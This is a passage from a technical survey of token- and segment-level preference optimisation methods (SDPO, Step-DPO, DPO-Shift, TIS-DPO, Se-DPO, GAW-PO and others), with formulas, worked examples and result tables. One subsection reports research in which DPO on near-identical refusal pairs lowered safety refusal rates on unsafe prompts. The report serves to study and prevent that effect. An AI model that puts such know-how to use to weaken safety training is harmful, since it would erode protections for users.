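In a single response, the values at each token cancel in the sum, so the chosen and rejected responses can have any length. This requires each token to fully determine the next state of the text. But in a dialogue, the partner replies between the model's turns, and nobody can compute the probability of those replies.

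Ma and colleagues use a different formula to get around this. They write *d*(*h*, *y*) for how often a policy reaches history *h* and then produces turn *y*. The reward of one turn is then

$$r(h,y) = \beta\ln\frac{d^{*}(h,y)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h,y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

where $d^*$ belongs to the best policy and *Z* is the same constant for every turn. Adding up the rewards of $T_+$ chosen and $T_-$ rejected turns leaves a remainder in the margin:

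$$\beta\,(T_+ - T_-)\ln Z$$

The $\ln Z$ term cancels only if the two segments have the same number of turns. With five chosen turns and three rejected ones, an unknown $2\beta\ln Z$ would remain.

The researchers tested unequal lengths as well. These are the scores in conversations between two copies of the model.

| Chosen turns | Rejected turns | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 3.28 |
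| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.77 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3 | training collapsed | training collapsed |
| 3 | 5 | training collapsed | training collapsed |

Equal lengths worked better, in line with the theory, but the missing constant probably did not cause the collapses, because leaving a constant out of the margin changes the update's strength factor but not its direction. Both collapses happened when the rejected stretch was longer, so the loss may have lowered the probability of more text than it raised.

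Ma and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the rejected segment to be the same length as the chosen one can bring in turns that were irrelevant or good, and can leave out turns that were at fault. However, they know of no theory that would support unequal lengths.

### Finding the error, and what comes after it

All these methods need a way to locate the fault or rank the alternatives at each point. For dubbing, measuring duration is enough, though SSPO also uses two existing models to filter out poor translations. The other methods use GPT-4, GPT-4o, a smaller general-purpose model or the model in training as the judge, except for Full-Step-DPO, which trains a new scorer.

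The reliability of such judges depends on the task. Three of SDPO's authors checked GPT-4o's choice of turn in 40 pairs. On average they called 27.3 choices correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong. Most of the ambiguous choices were reasonable but possibly not the best, which is hard to avoid when the "error" is a tactless remark in a negotiation. A wrong choice does more harm here than in a pair of whole responses, because the pair contains little besides the chosen segment. If GPT-4 mistakes a sound step of a calculation for the first error, Step-DPO uses the entire pair to make that step less likely.

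Replacement segments from a stronger model are not necessarily better for training. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the new endings for SDPO, they scored higher than those written by the model being trained, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11 instead of 8.42. Ma and colleagues suggest this happened because the model assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's turns than to the rejected ones. Sampling from the model itself avoids this mismatch but takes time. SSPO's sampling took about three hours on eight GPUs, and its training took an hour and a half.

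There is a case for leaving out the steps after the first error. In the shopping example, "20 − 18 = 2" is wrong only because of the step before it, and a model that has learned to write 17 will subtract 17. But if the model had also got the subtraction wrong, a pair about the second step would not address that mistake. It would be found only in another solution that got the second step right and the third wrong. Step-DPO can therefore train on a later error only if the data contain a solution that is correct up to that error, whereas the methods with a pair at every step cover later steps from the start.

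## Why near-identical pairs can make the chosen answer less likely

A pair that differs in one segment shows where the fault is, but training on it with DPO may make both the faulty segment and its correction less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the DPO loss.

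Ordinary preference pairs can also make the chosen answer less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a small Pythia model trained on Anthropic's conversations assigned less and less probability to both the chosen and rejected responses, while the gap between them grew.

### A difference can grow while both sides fall

In the earlier Danube pair, the chosen response had a log-ratio of +20 and the rejected one −20, which at β = 0.1 gives a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Log-ratios of −5 and −45 also differ by 40, so they give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference model, rather than about 500 million times more likely.

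The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. The loss doesn't depend on which ones. Suppose again that a model can give only three answers to the question of where the Danube ends, and that the pair prefers the Black Sea to the Adriatic:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Black Sea (chosen) | 30% | 60% | 6% |
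| The Adriatic Sea (rejected) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| I don't know | 20% | 30% | 93% |

Both policies make the chosen answer six times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss at any β. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Starting from a policy with the lowest possible DPO loss, one can shrink the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor and give the freed probability to any other responses without changing the loss.

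Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as "It flows into the Black Sea". Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse responses.

### Starting from a model that imitates the chosen responses

Rafailov and colleagues, in the paper that derived DPO token by token, explain displacement by the choice of reference model. For any policy, the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses is

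$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls below it as soon as the policy changes. In the first example with three answers, the best policy at β = 1 raised "The Black Sea" from 30% to 68%, but the average implicit reward fell to 0.3 × 0.82 − 0.2 × 0.18 − 0.5 × 1.18 = −0.38, because the two answers that became less likely made up 70% of the reference model's responses.

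Developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO. The reference model's own responses then resemble the chosen ones, so the chosen ones should lose probability on average. When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on summaries this way, the implicit rewards of both responses fell. Without the fine-tuning, the rewards showed no clear trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

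The argument is exact only if the fine-tuned model reproduces the whole distribution of chosen responses. It also doesn't explain why some pairs cause more displacement than others.

### Updates that overlap

The other two explanations concern the similarity of the responses. Let $g_+$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the chosen response fastest, and $g_-$ the same for the rejected one. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_+ - g_-$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

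$$\text{chosen: } \|g_+\|^2 - g_+\!\cdot g_- \qquad\quad \text{rejected: } g_+\!\cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2$$

The difference between the two changes is $\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin cannot shrink. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ exceeds $\|g_+\|^2$. For example, with two parameters and gradients $g_+ = (1, 0)$ and $g_- = (2, 1)$, the overlap is 2. The chosen response changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one by 2 − 5 = −3, so both fall and the margin grows by 2.

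The chosen response becomes less likely only if the two responses' gradients overlap and the rejected response's gradient is longer. If the gradients were identical, the update would be zero. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a related theorem, and in its training run the chosen response slowly gained probability, then lost it.

Updates for different pairs can also affect the same responses. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as did another response with a similar meaning. After one step on a batch of related pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

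Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the main culprits are pairs with a small *edit distance*, meaning that few token changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues instead look at the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token. They add up these vectors over each response, call the sums $H_+$ and $H_-$, and define a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_+\!\cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$$

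This has the same form as the condition above, with hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation considerably simplifies a real network, so the researchers tested the score on two public datasets. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all the groups sorted by edit distance.

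That result is evidence against edit distance as a general warning sign, but UltraFeedback is a poor test of corrected segments because different models wrote its responses and its closest pairs may contain no real difference. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a pair whose chosen and rejected responses are both the word "Female".

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues also reduced the problem to one-token responses. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. After fine-tuning a model on the chosen tokens, they trained it with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the chosen token's average probability at the start and at its lowest point.

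| Model | Preference | Chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | No, with a leading space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | yes, with a leading space | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes | – |
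| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The probability went to other spellings of the chosen token when the two tokens were opposites, which is harmless, but much of it could go to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings. Models without the fine-tuning behaved similarly, so the account by Rafailov and colleagues can't fully explain the effect.

The reversal has a geometric cause. A language model stores a vector for every token. Training on "No" over "Never" favours other tokens whose vectors align with the vector of "No" minus that of "Never". Suppose the vectors have just two components, agreement and emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). The difference is (0.2, −1). Its dot product with "Yes", at (1, 0), is 0.2, while its dot product with "Nope", at (−1, 0), is −0.2. Both tokens in the pair express disagreement, so the subtraction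 removes nearly all of it, and the small remainder may point towards agreement.

### Refusals that taught models to comply

The same can happen with whole sentences. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, Razin and colleagues had a model write two responses, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same kind. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

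DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. This wasn't the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

The refusal rate fell when the researchers trained on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals. It did not fall when they used human-labelled responses from a range of other models, and in that case the chosen responses became more likely.

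### What carries over to corrected segments

Correcting a single segment produces an extremely similar pair. In the shopping example, the comparison is almost entirely between the two totals, 17 and 18 euros, much like the choice between "No" and "Never". Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of writing 17, 60% of writing 18 and 10% of writing another number, and training changes these to 20%, 1% and 79%. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.53, but the model now writes the correct total, 17, less often.

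This example is invented, and the three explanations don't all predict it. In a corrected pair, the model wrote the rejected response and somebody else edited it. The identity used by Rafailov and colleagues therefore predicts that the rejected responses lose probability on average, unless the developer first fine-tunes the model on the corrections. If two responses differ in one word, $H_+$ and $H_-$ are almost equal and the hidden-state score is near zero. A pair with a much longer rejected response can score far higher, so tiny corrections aren't the worst case under that score either.

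Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, provide more direct evidence. They collected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions to competition problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct only the faulty steps. They dropped a pair if more than 60% of the corrected solution was new, so the corrections weren't always small. With DPO on about 4,000 such pairs, the implicit reward of the chosen solutions stopped growing in the later stages of training, while that of the rejected ones dropped sharply. This is stagnation rather than displacement in the strict sense, but it went along with almost no progress in mathematics:

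| Training on the same pairs | Mathematics (six tests) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 84.7% |
| Separate term for each response | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| Separate terms with a moving threshold | 52.1% | 84.8% |

The loss with separate terms is $-\ln\sigma(r_+) - \ln\sigma(-r_-)$, where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the implicit rewards of the correct and incorrect solutions. If $r_+$ is 0 and $r_-$ is −4, DPO's strength factor is only 0.018, even though the correct solution is no more likely than it was under the reference model. With separate terms, the strength factor for the correct solution is still 0.5.

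Supervised fine-tuning has the reverse problem. Raising the likelihood of the correct solution also raised the likelihood of the faulty one, because the two share most of their text.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) also tracked the probabilities in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4-turbo revise responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran DPO on the resulting pairs. Implicit rewards were high at first and low later, but DPO showed the same pattern on unrevised pairs. The revisions also changed much of the text. The two responses in a revised pair shared only 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 39% for pairs sampled from the same model. It therefore remains an inference that displacement gets worse as corrections get smaller.

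### Ways to hold the chosen answer up

Pal and colleagues' remedy, *DPO-Positive*, adds a penalty to the loss when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In this section's opening example, log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −45 for the rejected one would incur the penalty, but +20 and −20 would not. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model whose developers tried several methods and chose DPO-Positive, though their choice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. According to the report, studies found DPO-Positive better than DPO particularly for pairs with small edit distances.

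A penalty on the whole response may not apply when a corrected segment becomes less likely. For example, if the shared opening has a log-ratio of +4 and the corrected segment has one of −3, the total is +1 and there is no penalty. Applying the penalty to the segment alone would fix this.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number *f* slightly below 1:

$$-\ln\sigma(r_+ - f\,r_-)$$

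In the two-parameter example, *f* = 0.5 would stop the chosen response from falling, but the margin would grow by only 0.5 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues prove that if $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ is positive, a small DPO-Shift step leaves the chosen response more likely than the same DPO step would. The margin grows less than under DPO only if $g_+\!\cdot g_-$ is smaller than $\|g_-\|^2$. On the UltraFeedback test set, the first condition held for 71% of pairs and the second for 82%, so the trade-off is common. With *f* = 1.05, training collapsed and the model produced unreadable text.

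After ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B gave the tokens of new chosen responses a typical probability of about 5%. After DPO-Shift with *f* = 0.95, the figure was 22%. Yet the DPO-Shift model scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below DPO's 6.51, so most of the displacement on this general dataset was probably harmless. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, of which seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen2-7B. The best improved the score by about 0.2 points, a modest gain for the best of 16 attempts. They did not compare DPO-Shift with other variants of DPO.

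With shared-prefix pairs, DPO-Shift would also affect the shared opening, because the chosen and rejected terms for those tokens no longer cancel. At *f* = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the opening's tokens get a net coefficient of 0.05 − 0.0475 = +0.0025 at the start of training. This might help, because it slightly reinforces the correct steps before the error.

Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also trained on pairs in which models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen responses. Their best loss for these pairs was designed to lower the likelihood of both responses, but lower the rejected one more. It improved the score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for DPO. A penalty like DPO-Positive's would counteract the intended drop in the chosen response's likelihood.

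### Filtering out similar pairs, or making them

Razin and colleagues recommend removing similar pairs. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and they rose more than with all pairs kept and a supervised fine-tuning term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again.

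Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that the discarded pairs, at least 85% of the data, may still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines the results into an update, without using a DPO-style loss on the similar pairs.

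Segment supervision needs near-identical pairs, so filtering them out would defeat its purpose. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a more suitable criterion, which favours pairs with many desired differences but a small total distance. A wrong sum and its correction are as close together as two refusals, but they differ in the error that training is meant to correct, while the refusals differ in little that matters.

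D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results support this distinction. In one dataset, GPT-4-turbo revised the model's response, and in another it wrote a new one. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses followed very similar curves during training. But on MixEval-Hard, the best DPO model trained on the revisions gained 0.6 points, while the best one trained on the new responses lost 5.0.

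The gain from the revisions also depended on the loss. It was 7.7 points with a loss that separately raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. On a later version of the test, the gains were much closer, at 6.0 points with that loss and 5.1 with DPO.

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) tested small corrections most directly, by training Qwen3-8B on school-level word problems it had failed 16 times in a row. Two sets of larger but equally correct rewrites produced only 54% and 45% of the improvement from minimal edits. The successful recipe combined DPO on the edited tokens with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The next table shows the improvement relative to that recipe.

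| DPO applied to | Alone | With supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Edited tokens only | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Restricting DPO to the edited tokens helped only when another loss term raised the probability of correct text. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers reached just 0.16 on its own, because the model rarely solved these problems.

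## Token weights computed from the models' own signals

Masks, corrections and shared-prefix pairs all require a person or another model to find the fault. Another group of methods needs only the whole-response label. These methods weight each token by an estimate of its importance, computed from quantities that language models already produce, such as probabilities, attention or gradients. The data remains as cheap to collect as DPO's, but the methods work only if a model's own signals can identify the important tokens.

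### One loss, many choices of weight

Write $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of a single token, with a plus sign for the chosen response and a minus sign for the rejected one. The weighted DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w_t^+\rho_t^+ \;-\; \beta\sum_t w_t^-\rho_t^-\Big)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and Mask-DPO uses weights of 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a token in the chosen response starts training with a coefficient of +0.05, which a weight of 2 raises to +0.10. The methods in this section are designed to use positive weights, so they can push the probability of a false sentence in a chosen response up more gently but, unlike fine-grained DPO, cannot push it down.

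Unequal token weights break DPO's derivation because each position then has its own partition function, and these no longer cancel once the two responses diverge. *Se-DPO* therefore presents its loss as an approximation, and *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) calls its loss a "contrastive surrogate". *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the leftover partition-function term can be dropped because it doesn't depend on the policy being trained. This holds for a single pair, where the term affects the strength of an update but not its direction, but over a dataset, dropping it changes how much each pair counts and so can change the ideal policy.

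Researchers also disagree about what a large weight does. *Se-DPO* describes it as loosening the KL penalty on a token, while *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tightening the penalty. The algebra supports Huang and colleagues. If a token has a reward of 0.2 and β is 0.1, its ideal log-ratio is 2 at a weight of 1 and 1 at a weight of 2, leaving the partition function aside. Early in training, though, a larger weight also gives the token a larger gradient. DPO runs are short and seldom reach the ideal policy, so this effect probably matters more in practice.

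### TDPO has no token weights

Despite its name, the method that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO) does not weight tokens differently. It subtracts a correction from the ordinary DPO margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\ln\sigma\big(\text{margin} - \alpha\beta\,[D(y_-) - D(y_+)]\big)$$

$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

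A log-ratio compares the two models' probabilities only for the token that appears in the response, while *D* compares them for the whole vocabulary at each position and adds up the differences. Zeng and colleagues found that under DPO the policy drifts away from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The correction restrains that drift. In the better of their two versions, α is 0.5 and, of the two responses' *D* values, only the rejected response's contributes to the parameter updates.

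In the margin itself, "Adriatic" still has the same coefficient as "Black Forest". The benefit of TDPO is that the model's responses are more varied. When a Pythia-2.8B model was trained on Anthropic's conversations, the entropy of its responses, a measure of variety, was 4.9 with TDPO and 3.2 with DPO. Agreement with the preferences was also higher, at 67% compared with 59%.

### Comparing a good model with a bad one

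Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, add weights to TDPO's loss. They compare two models, $\pi^+$, which leans towards good responses, and $\pi^-$, which leans towards bad ones. The weight of a token is

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi^+(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t|x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

where μ is 1 in the chosen response and −1 in the rejected one, and "clamp" cuts off values outside the stated limits. If $\pi^+$ gives a token a probability of 0.4 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.2, the token's weight is 2 in a chosen response and 0.5 in a rejected one. The theory behind this is *importance sampling*, which reweights the available data to imitate data one would rather have. Here, the preferred data would have the same expected reward at every token.

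Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways and trained Llama-2-7B with the token weights from each. The simplest way was to give one model two prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". A safety classifier classified 75.9% of the trained model's responses as safe, compared with 74.4% after DPO. Fine-tuning one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones gave 89.6%. Training one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels gave 96.7%, with almost no change in helpfulness.

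The gain is large, and it vanished when the researchers set all weights to 1 (74.9%). This shows that the weights matter, but not that they fall on the right tokens. The limits allow weights of up to 4.5 in the chosen response but only 1.6 in the rejected one, so the method can also shift emphasis towards the chosen response as a whole, much as DPO-Shift does. A good control would shuffle the weights within each response. Liu and colleagues instead tried random weights, which cut safe responses to 21%. But they describe a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for these weights, so about a quarter would have been negative, reversing the training on those tokens.

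Dutulescu and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, normalising the weights within each response. The method's average score over 11 benchmarks was only 0.3 points higher than DPO's. Those benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Rewards from an earlier DPO run

TGDPO stands for DPO with token-level reward guidance. The guidance comes from an ordinary DPO model that the developer has already trained. Its implicit reward for each token, $\hat r_t$, sets the weights of a new run:

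$$w_t^+ = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t^- = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r_t$$

A token in the chosen response gets less weight if the earlier model came to assign it a lower probability, and a token in the rejected response gets less weight if the earlier model came to assign it a higher one.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TGDPO had a win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.7% for DPO, and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, against 30.4%. The weights probably did not cause the difference. The experiment used α = 0.5 and an earlier model with β = 0.01, so the formula gives a token that the earlier run had made a hundred times more likely a weight of 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 4.6, or 1.02. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that raising α from 0.5 to 2 let them stop after 50 steps instead of a full pass over the data. Weights this close to 1 can hardly have such an effect, so their program may scale the rewards differently,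 or some other setting may have contributed.

Zhu and colleagues also took the rewards from a weaker DPO model, which scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7% for the earlier one. TGDPO then scored 42.8%, almost as much as before. They consider this a sign of robustness, but one would also expect a similar score if the weights made little difference.

### Where a judge looks

Huang and colleagues take their weights from *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Their method, AttentionPO, has four steps:

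1. The reference model reads both responses, without the preference label, and a request to name the better one as "A" or "B".
2. The program records how much attention the verdict token pays to each response token in the model's last layer.
3. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results.
4. It rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each response. The very first token gets a weight of exactly 1, because models attend to it heavily whatever it is.

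The weights are very uneven. In the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top token of a response typically had about 33 times the weight of an average one. The tokens with the largest average weights included "Yes", "No", "False" and parts of negations such as "doesn". Such words often decide whether an answer is right, but giving them more weight would not help with the Danube answer, where the error is in a name.

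Huang and colleagues report mixed results for AttentionPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6% before training, 49.0% after DPO and 60.8% after AttentionPO. On Arena-Hard, AttentionPO reached 52.1%, below DPO's 54.0%. On a version of Llama-3-8B with less prior training, AttentionPO beat DPO by 11 points on Arena-Hard but did slightly worse on length-corrected AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues also asked the Instruct model to divide each response into parts and score them from 1 to 5. This gave 61.4% on Arena-Hard, using a sixth of the pairs but five passes over them. Asking a model which parts matter may therefore work as well as reading its attention.

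### Weights that change during training

TIS-DPO, TGDPO and AttentionPO compute their weights once. Se-DPO recomputes its weights at every step because different tokens look important as the model learns.

The paper supports this with two measurements. In an ordinary DPO run on a small Qwen model, 56% of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth by size of implicit reward early in training were still in the top fifth at the end. In a separate run with Se-DPO's own weights, the figure was 33.6%. Chance would give 20%, so the early weights were a poor guide to the final ones, though this doesn't show that the final weights are better.

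To decide what the weights should be, the paper treats each implicit reward as a true value plus noise. It looks for the weights that make the weighted sum least noisy while keeping the total signal $\sum_t w_t|r_t|$ fixed. Minimising $\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2$ under that condition gives

$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward of a token and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of its noise. Of two tokens with the same reward, one with a quarter of the noise variance gets four times the weight.

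Neither quantity is known. Se-DPO uses the current implicit reward in place of $r_t$. In place of the noise it uses the reference model's *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Across positions, entropy and measured noise had a rank correlation of 0.86. Since dividing by an entropy near zero would give enormous weights, a tiny neural network with 65 parameters learns how to combine the two numbers. A training step then works as follows:

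1. The policy and the reference model process both responses, as in DPO.
2. The program computes the size of each token's implicit reward and the reference model's entropy at that position.
3. The small network turns these two numbers into a weight.
4. The program rescales the weights to average 1 within each response, so that the network can't lower the loss by scaling all of them together.
5. The weighted loss updates both the policy and the small network.

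For the first 4% of training, all weights are 1, because the implicit rewards start at zero and carry no information yet.

Se-DPO uses only the size of a token's implicit reward, not its sign. If the model has learned to disfavour a token in a chosen response, TGDPO would reduce that token's weight, but Se-DPO can give it a large one. Because the loss pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response, the large weight pushes this token's probability further in the wrong direction.

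The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two sets of preference labels, one from the reward model ArmoRM and one from the reward model PairRM. "Fixed weights" is a version of Se-DPO that computes the weights once, after the first 4% of training.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | MT-Bench, PairRM |
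|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| Fixed weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 | 42.3% | 31.2% | 8.0 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 | 43.9% | 34.3% | 8.0 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |

The largest gains over DPO are 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain comes with longer answers, but 9.2 points remain after correction for length. The DPO and TGDPO scores match those in Zhu and colleagues' paper to the decimal, so they probably come from that paper rather than new runs.

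On MT-Bench, however, Se-DPO lowered the score in both settings. With PairRM's labels, the model scored 9.6 for writing but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. A method that had learned to locate errors should do well in the last three subjects.

The gains were also smaller on two smaller models, at 3 to 6 points, and depended on when the weights took effect. With Llama-3.2-3B, Se-DPO scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard when the weights applied from the start of training, 28.8% when they applied after 4% of it, 22.8% after 20% and 25.2% after half. DPO scored 23.2%. Se-DPO's scores neither rose nor fell steadily with the delay, which suggests that the score from a single run can be off by several points.

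### Sparing what the chosen response also needs

GAW-PO gives a weaker penalty to rejected tokens that the model needs to generate the chosen response. A rejected response contains correct calculations and sensible phrasing, and penalising these can make the chosen response less likely too.

The previous section gave the condition for this side effect in terms of gradients. With token weights, one small update changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

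$$\|g_+\|^2 - \sum_t w_t\,(g_+\!\cdot g_t)$$

where $g_+$ is the gradient of the chosen response and $g_t$ that of a single rejected token. The product $g_+\!\cdot g_t$ has a simple meaning. It measures how much more likely the rejected token would become if the model took a small step towards the chosen response. If it is large, penalising the token works against the chosen response.

GAW-PO computes this alignment twice for every rejected token, once with the chosen response of the same pair and once with the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. It takes the larger value, $s_t$, and sets

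$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{k}|s_{k}|}\right)$$

The chosen response's tokens keep a weight of 1. Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, every rejected token gets a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. So all penalties are weaker than in DPO, including those on actual errors.

This example uses the faulty shopping solution from the section on shared-prefix pairs as the rejected response and a correct solution in different words as the chosen response. It treats each step as one token, assumes $\|g_+\|^2$ is 10, and uses invented alignments.

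| Rejected step | Alignment | DPO | GAW-PO | Same weight for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 12 + 5 = 18 | −3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 20 − 18 = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Change in the chosen response | | −2 | +7.1 | +4.1 |

DPO makes the correct solution less likely because penalising "4 × 3 = 12" in the rejected response also lowers the probability of the same calculation in the chosen response. GAW-PO prevents this drop in probability and penalises the false total about twice as strongly as the correct product. But DPO-Shift with *f* = 0.49, which gives every rejected token a weight of 0.49, also prevents the drop and needs no gradients for individual tokens.

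Dutulescu and colleagues give a real example from a chemistry question where the rejected answer called two oxides "strongly basic (acidic)". The token "acid" got a low weight for osmium tetroxide, which is acidic, and a high weight for aluminium oxide, which reacts as both an acid and a base. A rule based on the word alone would have given both occurrences the same weight.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge.

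| Training | β | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 41.0 |
| TIS-DPO | 0.1 | 41.3 |
| GAW-PO | 0.1 | 42.0 |
| GAW-PO | 0.002 | 47.8 |
| Same weight for all rejected tokens | 0.002 | 45.7 |
| Random weights | 0.002 | 44.5 |

At β = 0.1, GAW-PO had the best score on eight of the 11 benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 29.8%, below DPO's 33.3% and the model's 31.5% before training. Its average lead of one point is hard to interpret because GAW-PO ran at five times DPO's learning rate.

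In a separate comparison with equal learning rates, DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost nearly all its ability at β = 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest score. One of the two controls, a uniform weight of 0.49, produced about three-quarters of GAW-PO's gain over the untrained model, so most of the benefit comes from weaker penalties in general.

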